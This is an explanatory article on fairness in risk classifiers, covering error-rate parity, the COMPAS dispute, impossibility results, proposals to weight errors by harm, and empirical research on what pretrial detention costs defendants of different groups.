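# Weighting classification errors by the harm they do to each group

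## What does it mean for a classifier's errors to be equal across groups?

Algorithmic fairness is a field shared by computer science, law and philosophy that studies whether automated predictions about people treat social groups fairly. Many of those predictions come from classifiers, which take facts about a person and return one of two answers, such as "detain" or "release". Every classifier in practical use makes mistakes, and a common test of fairness compares how often it makes each kind of mistake in each group, for instance among Black and white defendants. Some critics think the test should also measure how much harm the mistakes do, because the same mistake can harm one group more than another. Their argument relies on the standard definitions of error rates and on a mathematical result about how far those rates can be equal across groups.

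### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Most classifiers of this sort work in two steps. A statistical model gives each person a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to have a trait that the decision-maker cannot yet observe, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. The decision-maker then chooses a threshold and acts on everyone whose score reaches it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) writes this rule as d(x) = 1 when s(x) ≥ t, where x is the visible facts about the person, s(x) is the score, t is the threshold, and d(x) = 1 means "detain".

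A court that follows such a rule decides correctly when it detains someone who would have reoffended (a true positive) or releases someone who does not reoffend (a true negative). It errs when it detains someone who would not have reoffended (a false positive) or releases someone who reoffends (a false negative).

Two invented groups of 1,000 defendants make the arithmetic easier to follow. In group A, 400 people would reoffend if released and 600 would not. In group B, 200 would and 800 would not. The share of a group that has the trait is its base rate, so the base rate is 40% in A and 20% in B. Suppose a classifier produces these results:

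| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, detained (true positive) | 300 | 150 |
| Would reoffend, released (false negative) | 100 | 50 |
| Would not reoffend, detained (false positive) | 120 | 160 |
| Would not reoffend, released (true negative) | 480 | 640 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the classifier flags. It is 20% in both groups (120 of 600 in group A and 160 of 800 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier misses, and it is 25% in both. The error rates are therefore equal, but group B has 40 more wrongful detentions because it has more people without the trait.

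The false positive rate is easy to misread because it divides by everyone who would not have reoffended, rather than by everyone detained. The court detains 310 people in group B, of whom 160 would not have reoffended. That is more than half of those detained, but the false positive rate is still 20%. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly divides by the people flagged when it defines the false positive rate.) The share of flagged people who have the trait is called the positive predictive value. It is 71% in group A and 48% in group B.

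The word "positive" can also mislead, because the same type of harm, a burden on someone who did not warrant it, is a false positive in some settings and a false negative in others. In detention, "positive" means flagged as dangerous, so the error that hurts the person judged is a false positive. In lending, it usually means approved, so the harmful error is a false negative, in which the bank turns away a creditworthy applicant. Ramnarayan (2018) follows the lending convention in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* and is therefore concerned with false negatives.

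### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

The best-known formal version of the test comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y for the truth about a person (1 if the person has the trait, 0 if not), Ŷ for the classifier's answer and G for the group. Equalized odds requires both of these to hold:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

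P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The equation with Y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal across groups. The equation with Y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and therefore the false negative rates too, since the two rates add up to 100% within each group. The classifier in the table satisfies both equations.

Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that keeps only the equation with Y = 1. Hardt and his co-authors had cases like lending in mind, where Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but the requirement doesn't restrict how the bank treats people who would default. Which errors the equation covers therefore depends on how the outcomes and decisions are labeled. Corbett-Davies and Goel code refusing a loan as the positive decision, so they describe equal opportunity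 as equality of false positive rates. A court that labeled reoffending as Y = 1 and copied the original formula would equalize the rate at which future reoffenders are released, while the rate of wrongful detention could still differ between groups.

Both definitions were a reply to an older and simpler idea, that a classifier should select the same proportion of each group. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, found two faults in it. First, a lender could choose carefully among the applicants of one group and more or less at random among those of another, and still satisfy the rule as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, equal selection rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A court that predicted perfectly would detain 400 people in group A and 200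 in group B. If it had to detain 300 in each, it would release 100 people in A who go on to reoffend and detain 100 in B who would not have reoffended.

A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds because its error rates are zero for every group. The criterion also gets easier to satisfy as prediction improves, which gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data on every group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to satisfy it without retraining the model, by setting a separate threshold on the existing scores for each group, with some randomization where necessary. Some people still defend equal selection rates. Ramnarayan thought they might come closer to fairness where past mistreatment explains why the base rates differ.

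### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the year equalized odds appeared, the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of a risk score called COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now equivant, sold COMPAS to courts and other agencies in the United States. The score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

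For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Of those who were arrested again, 48% had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants who were arrested again. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

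The company, equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists had made the wrong comparison because their statistics ignored the two groups' different base rates. It tested instead for predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive values, and COMPAS did reasonably well. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of Black defendants rated higher-risk reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants rated higher-risk. Other analysts defended the tool as calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the same data and found that each side had its facts right. The scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the disputed cutoffs, but the error rates differed widely between the groups. Raising the cutoff, as some critics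 of ProPublica wanted, did not remove the gap.

ProPublica's dataset has a flaw that went unnoticed for about three years. To follow everyone for two years, ProPublica should have dropped all defendants scored after April 1, 2014. Instead, it dropped only those who had not reoffended and kept 998 who had. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, removed those 998, and the base rates fell from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The predictive values also fell, to 55% and 49%. The error rates that had caused the dispute barely changed. The false positive rates stayed the same because they are calculated only from defendants who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates came out at 28% and 49%.

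A false positive in these numbers is a person with a higher-risk label, and the data do not show that a judge detained that person because of the label. The base rates are rates of arrest, which can differ from rates of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offence.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

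We can use simple algebra to explain how both camps could be right. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

- The classifier correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people.
- For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. That follows from the definition of PPV.
- Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the trait gives the false positive rate.

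The result is the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates. Everything on the right-hand side is equal except p/(1 − p), so the false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or never catches anybody. In the table of groups A and B, the error rates are equal instead, so the predictive values have to differ, at 71% and 48%.

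The COMPAS counts necessarily fit the formula. The formula can also be used to estimate how much of the gap in false positive rates came from the difference in base rates, a question the two sides mostly did not address. Suppose the score had been equally predictive for both groups, at the overall value of 61%, and had missed 37% of reoffenders in each. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap would have remained. That does not make the gap harmless, and a court could still decide that it mattered more than predictive parity.

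The identity concerns yes-or-no answers. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a matching result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups among people who have the trait, and the same average score across groups among people who do not. All three can hold only if the score predicts everyone perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to a judge who assigns risks by intuition.

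Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with equality on a single error measure, such as the false negative rate, but not with equality on both false positive and false negative rates. Even then, any method that achieves calibration and equality on one measure does no better than taking an existing classifier and replacing a portion of its predictions with random ones.

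### How much unfairness there is to distribute

The impossibility results are all-or-nothing: they establish that some condition must fail, and apart from the approximate version they say little about by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the quantity. Their result covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome,

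error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

Error imbalance is a weighted sum of two differences between the groups' average scores, one among people with the trait and one among people without it. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in actual outcomes between members of the two groups who have the same score. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the actual outcome. The bracket measures how much more common group A is among people with the trait than among people without it. The authors call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

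The formula also works for a classifier that gives only two answers, if we treat each answer as a score. In the example, 62% of the people the classifier flags would reoffend, as would 12% of the rest. Using those percentages as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.152. Group A makes up 67% of the reoffenders and 43% of the non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.238. Multiplying the mean squared error by this difference gives a budget of about 0.036. Since the classifier satisfies equalized odds, the imbalance is zero and the whole budget is miscalibration. Halving both error rates would cut the budget to about 0.022. Changing the thresholds without improving accuracy would only replace one kind of unfairness with another.

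Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. Models with more information about each defendant were more accurate and had smaller budgets. Standard software for correcting unfairness tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and when it lowered accuracy, the total grew. So the common view that accuracy and fairness conflict is at best partly right, at least for yes-or-no outcomes. When outcomes can take many values, a more accurate model can have a larger budget.

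The sum can hide unfairness, because unfairness toward one group can cancel unfairness toward the other. Elzayn and Goldin offer the identity as a description and do not say which division of the budget is right in a given field. The identity also has no term for how much an error harms the person who suffers it. In the example, each of the 120 wrongful detentions in group A counts the same as each of the 160 in group B, even if a night in jail does more harm to members of one group than the other.

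## Why might equal error rates still be unfair?

Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018), in *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, build their account of fairness on that missing quantity. They argue that anyone who wants to know whether an algorithmic decision is fair has to work out what it will foreseeably do to people's well-being. Their case against relying on error rates alone has four steps:

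1. The fairness of a decision depends on its effects on well-being.
2. The effect of a decision on someone is the difference between how that person's life goes after it and how it would have gone otherwise.
3. The same mistake can cost the members of one group more than the members of another.
4. A classifier can therefore have equal error rates and still burden one group more than the other.

The paper's abstract contains the first two steps. Ramnarayan also attributes the claim about unequal costs to the paper, and mentions the effects of wrongful imprisonment on African-American communities as one of the paper's examples. Wood and Altman also presented the argument in a talk at Harvard. Joho the Blog published live notes on the talk, titled *A Harm-reduction framework for algorithmic accountability*, with a warning to expect mistakes and bad paraphrases, so anything known only from the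 talk is less certain than what is in the paper.

### Harm as the difference between two lives

The second step borrows from the statistics of cause and effect. Each defendant has two possible futures, one after detention and one after release. If W is a person's well-being, then

harm of detention = W(if released) − W(if detained)

Altman used smoking to explain the idea in the talk. To know how smoking affects people, a researcher has to consider what would happen if they did not smoke, which might include gaining weight. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers estimate the average effect of a court decision by comparing similar people whom courts treated differently.

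This definition also counts harm from correct decisions. A defendant who would have reoffended still loses something by going to jail, although an error rate counts that detention as a success. The definition can also give awkward results for people who are already badly off. A defendant with no job, for example, may lose less in wages from detention than one with steady work. Ramnarayan's point about money has the opposite effect, because a poor applicant suffers more from losing a given sum than a rich one does.

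How harmful detention by algorithm looks also depends on what the evaluator compares it with. It may look very harmful compared with release, but like an improvement compared with detention by a judge who has no algorithm. According to the notes, the speakers thought discarding the risk score could do more damage than keeping it, and cited research by Jon Kleinberg in which algorithms showed less bias than judges in pretrial decisions. The blogger was not sure of having understood that finding correctly.

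The talk described well-being using four dimensions from social science: wealth, health, life satisfaction and the meaningful choices open to a person. Researchers disagree about which matters most. Altman said that a prison sentence reduces all four and that the damage lasts, so an evaluator has to follow people over many years. In *Ocasio-Cortez is right, algorithms are biased — but we can make them fairer*, an opinion article for The Hill, Wood and Altman recommend this method, which social scientists call life course analysis. They would apply it to four choices: how developers design the algorithm, what data they train it on, how they apply it to each person, and how officials use the result.

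### Juveniles and adults

If a court makes both kinds of mistake equally often for juvenile and adult defendants, the juveniles still carry the greater burden, because they have more years ahead of them for a jail sentence to affect.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 600 juveniles and 600 adults would not reoffend, and a court wrongly detains 120 from each group. The false positive rate is 20% for both. Suppose detention damages every remaining year of a person's life, and the juveniles have 50 years left while the adults have 25. The errors then damage 6,000 years of juveniles' lives and 3,000 years of adults' lives. Averaged over all 600 people in each group, that is 10 years per juvenile and 5 per adult. To reduce the juveniles' average harm to the adults' level, the court would have to cut the juvenile false positive rate to 10%.

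The result depends heavily on the assumption that the damage lasts. If it faded after five years, both groups would lose the same amount. Adults may also lose more at the start, since they are more likely to have a job, a lease or children to look after. The example still shows that equal error rates don't guarantee equal burdens, but we would need evidence to say which group bears more.

Equal error rates can also burden one group more than another when every mistake does the same harm. Wood and Altman point out that even a tool that is right 99% of the time makes mistakes, and that Black defendants are more exposed to them because they are already overrepresented in the criminal justice system. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 10,000 residents. Among the people police bring to court, 600 from the first and 150 from the second would not reoffend. With a false positive rate of 20% in both,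 the court wrongly detains 120 residents of the first neighborhood and 30 of the second, so a resident of the first is four times as likely to be wrongly jailed.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn against using the false positive rate to measure how well a group is doing. Suppose police in the first neighborhood arrest another 600 people who pose little risk, and the court releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, even though the same 120 people are wrongly in jail and 600 more people have been arrested.

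### Which unequal burdens are unfair?

The four steps end with an unequal burden, but calling it unfair requires a further premise. Altman and colleagues describe two ways a decision can be unfair. It can predictably harm some people far out of proportion to the good it does elsewhere. It can also be regressive, meaning that disadvantaged groups bear more harm than others for the same social benefit.

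In the talk, Wood and Altman named four patterns instead:

- **Dominated:** every group bears a higher burden than it needs to for the same social benefit.
- **Unprogressive:** the relative burden is higher for people who are already worse off.
- **Individually catastrophic:** a wrong decision does extreme damage to the well-being of members of an identifiable class.
- **Group punishment:** the decision affects an entire disadvantaged class.

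The unprogressive pattern is close to the paper's idea of a regressive decision. The dominated pattern is different in kind because it involves no gap between groups, only a system that is needlessly harsh on everybody. Group punishment involves spillover harm, which is the damage to the families and neighbors of people a court detains.

The juvenile example does not fit this scheme neatly. Young defendants lose more, but being young is not usually a form of disadvantage, so their burden may not be regressive. It would then have to count as disproportionate or catastrophic, and the paper's word for the necessary degree, "unconscionably", leaves a lot of room for judgment. Race fits the scheme better. At the end of the talk, Altman asked whether bad decisions that prevent the same amount of social harm hurt Black defendants relatively more than white defendants. This is an empirical question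 that nobody can answer from error rates.

### Comparing one person's harm with another's

The speakers accepted that a fair decision requires comparing how good or bad an outcome is for different people, which is called its utility. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such comparisons have any factual basis. For example, two people detained for the same week may describe the experience in the same words even though they suffered very differently.

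A court can count wrongful detentions without knowing what each one felt like, and a supporter of equal error rates can treat this as a decisive advantage. Anyone with the data can check the count, no group gains by exaggerating its suffering, and no official has to declare that a night in jail matters less for some citizens than for others.

One reply is that counting errors already involves a comparison, since it gives every wrongful detention the same weight. Ramnarayan observes that equalizing the rate of mistakes is the same as equalizing their expected impact when mistakes affect all groups equally. When they don't, a court that equalizes only the rate has in effect set every group's weight to one. Choosing which rate to equalize also requires a judgment about harm. An appendix to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) recommends equal opportunity when people agree that the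 harm comes from false negatives, as in cancer screening, and equal false positive rates when they agree that it comes from false positives. And a court that sets any threshold for detention has already compared harms to two people by weighing a defendant's liberty against a possible victim's injury.

Supporters of equal error rates can reply that giving wrongful detentions equal weight could express people's equal standing. Elections give each adult one vote although some people have far more at stake in the result, and nobody takes this to mean that the stakes are equal. The argument seems a good defense of equal rates as a way to show respect, but it doesn't support them as a way to spread harm evenly, and much of the anger about COMPAS was about harm.

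To show that equal error rates leave unequal burdens, a critic only needs to know that detention harms one group more, not how much more. If one group loses more wealth, health, life satisfaction and choice, we can tell that it is harmed more without weighing the four against each other. The comparison is harder when these dimensions conflict, as they might for a juvenile who loses more years and an adult who loses a family home, or when a court needs an exact number to set a rate.

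### Hellman and the balance between two mistakes

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) defends error rates on other grounds. She separates what to believe from what to do. How sure we need to be before we act depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In one of her examples, a family finds a bat in the house, and a doctor recommends rabies shots for the baby because untreated rabies kills, even though the doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has it. In another, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is so much worse than a wrongful award of damages.

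Hellman concludes that predictive parity, the measure equivant favored, tells a court what to believe about a defendant, while fairness mostly concerns how the court acts. She proposes looking at the ratio between the false positive rate and the false negative rate, and calls equality of that ratio across groups error ratio parity. She illustrates it with an invented medical test given to 100 "Greens" and 100 "Blues":

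| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results that are correct | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Healthy people who test positive | 20 of 34 (59%) | 5 of 62 (8%) |
| Sick people who test negative | 6 of 66 (9%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |

The test has, or nearly has, predictive parity, but the ratio of its false positive rate to its false negative rate is about 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. If a parole board produced the same numbers, it would seem to be treating Greens as airport security treats possible terrorists, where the main fear is missing one, and Blues as a criminal court treats the accused.

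Hellman then concedes that the appearance is misleading, because a single standard applied in good faith to groups with different base rates will usually produce different ratios. She treats a gap as a reason for suspicion, not as unfair in itself. It gives officials a reason to spend money checking whether arrest data exaggerate one group's offending, and to ask whether an accurate prediction perpetuates a past injustice. For example, a parole board that counts childhood abuse as a risk factor may be right about the risk but still harm a person a second time for having been a victim.

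Hellman's ratio is a weaker guide to burdens than equalized odds. If both error rates are 10% in one group and 30% in the other, the ratio is 1 in each, though people in the second group face three times the risk of either mistake. The claim that mistakes cost groups differently is also hard to reconcile with her argument. She wants decision-makers to strike the same balance between the two errors for both groups, and she describes the two contexts as otherwise the same, since in each it is dangerous to release some people and harmful to hold others. If wrongful detention harms Black defendants more, the reasoning behind the rabies shots seems to call for more caution before detaining them, and so for a different balance. Yet she regards a lower standard of proof for one race as plainly disparate treatment. She also compares only people whom the algorithm scores, whereas the legal scholar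 Aziz Huq would include others in the same racial group, such as potential victims of crime.

### Long's case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80% of the Bs are right in both sections. But the false positive rate, which is the share of papers deserving an A that receive a B, is 2 in 20 (10%) in section 1 and 4 in 10 (40%) in section 2.

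Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but received a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to section 2. The teacher used the same rubric for everyone, and Filbert's paper would have received the same B in section 1.

I would not call the example airtight, a skeptic might say, and the arithmetic gives some support to that.

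The teacher gives only As and Bs. The As are right 18 times in 20 in section 1 but only 6 times in 10 in section 2, so only the Bs are equally reliable in both sections. A teacher who applies one rubric to everyone can also produce these numbers, but only if the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers on average. Neither point supports Filbert's complaint, because neither suggests that the teacher treated his section differently.

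In Long's other example, which is harder to answer, a county uses COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had a higher base rate than white defendants, so equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them. A higher threshold spares some Black defendants wrongful jailing when the decision is about detention, but in the cash program it would deny some of them money. Equalizing these rates requires the same adjustment whether the decision helps people or hurts them, so it cannot reliably protect anyone's interests.

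Long thinks some disparities are unfair. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, a court that detained everyone who scored 8 would accept a 20% risk of wrongly detaining a white defendant and a 40% risk of wrongly detaining a Black defendant. It would be treating wrongful detention as less serious when it happens to Black people. Long also accepts that mistakes can be worse for one group, and says there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. In that case, different thresholds may be justified or even required.

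Long and Altman and colleagues agree that harm matters but disagree about where it should enter the decision. Under harm-weighted parity, a court multiplies each group's error rate by its harm weight and makes the products equal. If the weights are the same, this requires the equal error rates that Long rejects, and the teacher would have to change the standard for section 2 to satisfy Filbert. Long's objection counts against harm-weighted parity but not against weighing harm, since he would have the court use harm to set the threshold and then accept whatever error rates follow.

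Long also doubts that well-being is all that matters. Needless detention arguably violates a person's rights, and he leaves open how a court should balance the risk of violating rights against the risk of harm. Spillover harm is another puzzle, because a court that counts the suffering of a defendant's family and friends may have to be more willing to detain irritating people, because fewer people would miss them.

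### Harm that falls on everyone

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) thinks the fairness debate focuses too much on comparing groups. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he asks what we would say about COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. He argues that courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that defendants find hard to understand or challenge. Sabera makes a similar objection in *Beyond "Fairness"*, using the theory of punishment to argue that predictive tools infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual, however fair or accurate the tools become.

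Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Some employers have applicants answer set questions on video or play a game with a virtual balloon, and software then rates their personalities. One such tool, Retorio, gave the same performance a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the video. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. He thinks these tools demean applicants even if they treat every race and sex alike.

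He sees error rates as diagnostics that can alert people to a discriminatory system, but thinks they should never be constraints for a system to satisfy. He also credits the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. In most cases, he argues for other remedies, such as a right to appeal. Officials in the Netherlands used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. He admits that it is hard to test whether the focus on fairness delays deeper reforms.

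The hiring example relies more on comparing groups than Narayanan's argument needs. He notes that employers use these tools mostly for low-paid work, such as retail and call centers, so the harm falls on people with lower incomes. The usual measures miss this harm because they include only the people inside a single system. Altman and colleagues could capture it by comparing applicants' lives with and without the software, and their "dominated" pattern covers a tool that is needlessly bad for everyone.

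A court could satisfy harm-weighted parity without reading any case files. Suppose wrongful detention does twice as much harm to members of group A as to members of group B. If the court detained 25% of group A and 50% of group B by lottery, the two groups' harm-weighted false positive rates would be equal.

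## Do wrongful detention and wrongful release harm some groups more than others?

The factor of two in that lottery was invented, and a court that wanted to use harm weights would need one based on evidence. A harm weight depends on how severely a wrongful detention harms the person detained, but most research on race and jail measures how often courts detain members of each group. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports that in 2009, courts in the 75 largest American counties kept 39% of Black felony defendants in jail until their cases ended, compared with 31% of white defendants. In a separate review, Dobbie and Yang conclude that differences in risk cannot explain gaps like this one.

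It is difficult to study how severely wrongful detention harms people because nobody can tell which detained people would have reoffended if released. Researchers can estimate how detention affects defendants whose cases could have gone either way, but using this estimate as a harm weight assumes that wrongly detained people suffer about as much as those defendants do.

### What detention before trial does

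The best evidence comes from courts that assign cases to bail judges more or less at random. Some judges detain far more people than others, so one defendant may be detained and a similar one released because they had different judges. Suppose a strict judge detains 50% of defendants and a lenient judge 30%, and that 55% of the strict judge's defendants are convicted, compared with 51% of the lenient judge's. Detention is 20 percentage points higher under the strict judge and conviction is 4 points higher, so detention raises the chance of conviction by 4/20, or 20 percentage points, for defendants whom one judge would detain and the other would release. Economists call these people marginal defendants. The method can't estimate the effect of detention on defendants whom every judge would treat alike, and it fails if strict judges also affect convictions in some other way.

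Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, applied the method to court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami. They found that detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty, but had no net effect on future crime.

The employment results are often cited but uncertain. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention had lowered the chance of having a formal job by 9.4 percentage points (standard error 5.7), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 2. Annual earnings fell by $948 (standard error $1,128). Dobbie and Yang add lost benefits to lost earnings and project a loss of $29,000 per marginal defendant over a working life, but warn that the underlying estimates are noisy. One component is a fall of $293 a year in unemployment insurance,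 although the average detained defendant received only $245. The clearest result is that detention cut the share of defendants who received the earned income tax credit, a federal benefit for low-paid workers, by 10.5 points (standard error 4.9).

Megan Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* also uses the assignment of cases in Philadelphia, where magistrates set bail and have no further role in the case. In one version of the paper, detention raises the chance of conviction by 6.2 percentage points from an average of 49%, a relative increase of 13%. In Stevenson's (2016) draft, detained defendants also received an average of 140 extra days of incarceration.

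New York produced larger numbers. Koppel, Bergin and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes*, studied 80,183 people arrested and arraigned in 2016, whose 63 judges had detention rates ranging from 18% to 51%. Any period of detention raised the chance of conviction by 24 percentage points and the chance of a jail or prison sentence by 35, each with a standard error of 4. (Their literature review gives Stevenson's result as 13 percentage points, apparently mistaking the relative increase for an absolute one.)

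Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, compared detained and released misdemeanor defendants in Harris County, Texas, instead of relying on the assignment of judges. The defendants they compared had the same bail amount and similar charges, demographics and criminal histories. Detained defendants were about 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to receive a jail sentence. This method can miss differences that are not in the records, such as the strength of the evidence, but a second test based on the timing of cases supported the same conclusion.

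In Harris County, detained defendants were also more likely to commit crimes later. This can be consistent with the finding of no net effect in Philadelphia and Miami. Jail prevents some crime while it lasts and may cause more afterward, and the balance could differ between people accused of misdemeanors and a sample that includes felonies. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* (2026) describes a newer study in which a week or more in jail raised the odds of both conviction and a new arrest. The roundup also reports that judges in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, granted 60% of prosecutors' requests for detention. In 43% of the cases where judges granted the request, prosecutors declined to pursue the charges or the case was dismissed. Those defendants were jailed without being convicted, though that doesn't prove they posed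 no danger.

### Whether detention costs some defendants more

Few of these studies separate the effect by race, and those that do disagree. Stevenson found effects of similar size for white and Black defendants in Philadelphia. Koppel and colleagues found that detention raised guilty pleas and convictions more for non-Black defendants, but jail and prison sentences more for Black defendants. Based on the latter findings, which group has the higher harm weight would depend on whether the weight is based on convictions or sentences.

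Dobbie and Yang give no separate employment estimates for Black and white defendants in their summary of the tax data, and such estimates would probably be too imprecise to show whether the effects differ. If a researcher split the Philadelphia and Miami sample into two equal groups, each estimate would have a standard error of about 8 points instead of 5.7, and the difference between them would have a standard error of about 11. The difference would need to exceed 22 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the whole estimated effect is only 9.4. To have a good chance of detecting that detention reduces one group's employment by 9.4 points more than the other's, researchers would need roughly eleven times as many defendants, or nearly four million.

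Income raises the same problem. Only 32% of the defendants detained in Philadelphia and Miami had a job in the year before arrest, so many had no job to lose. But their average income that year was $4,524, so a loss of $948 would be about a fifth of it, and the harm was mainly at the very bottom of the earnings distribution. The effects were also larger for people with no offense in the previous year, who are presumably among the most likely to be false positives. A court can't tell from these findings how the loss compares for a poor defendant and a better-off one, and few better-off defendants stay in jail because they can't afford bail.

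Time in jail is easier to measure. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research also summarizes a study of two metropolitan areas in which Black men tended to stay in jail longer before trial than white defendants. If that holds for people detained wrongly, wrongful detentions also tend to last longer for Black men, which makes them more severe. But the study reports an association in two places, and longer stays could partly reflect more serious charges.

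### What a criminal record costs in the job market

Detention leads to convictions, so part of its harm depends on how a conviction affects a person's prospects. The sociologist Devah Pager tested this in Milwaukee for *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003) by sending pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs. One member of each pair claimed a drug conviction and time in prison. The white pair applied to 150 employers and the Black pair to 200. The table gives the share of applications that led to a callback.

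| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 34% | 14% |
| Criminal record | 17% | 5% |
| Absolute loss | 17 points | 9 points |
| Relative loss | 50% | 64% |

A record reduced callbacks by a larger share for Black applicants but by a larger number for white applicants. Both descriptions are correct, but they imply opposite harm weights. A third measure is how many applications it takes to get a callback. At these rates, a white applicant needs about three without a record and six with one, while a Black applicant needs about seven without a record and 20 with one. The record therefore adds about three applications for a white applicant and 13 for a Black applicant. This measure seems closest to what a job-seeker would notice, which favors the view that a record harms Black applicants more.

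However, the sample was too small to give strong evidence on this point. A callback rate of 5% from 200 employers is ten callbacks, and Pager reported that the difference between the Black and white penalties was not statistically significant. Pager, Bruce Western and Naomi Sugie repeated the experiment in New York City. In *Sequencing Disadvantage* (2009), they reported that a record reduced positive responses by about 60% for Black applicants and 30% for white applicants, and that the difference was significant. The absolute loss would also be larger for Black applicants, unless they started with less than half as many positive responses as white applicants.

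For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious online job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City. Among employers that asked about records, applicants without a conviction received about 60% more callbacks than those with one. When new laws stopped employers from asking, white applicants' advantage in callbacks over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%. Some employers had apparently begun to treat race as a sign of a record. If so, the stigma of conviction also harms Black applicants whom no court ever detained, and comparing defendants with and without records would miss that harm.

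### Children and neighborhoods

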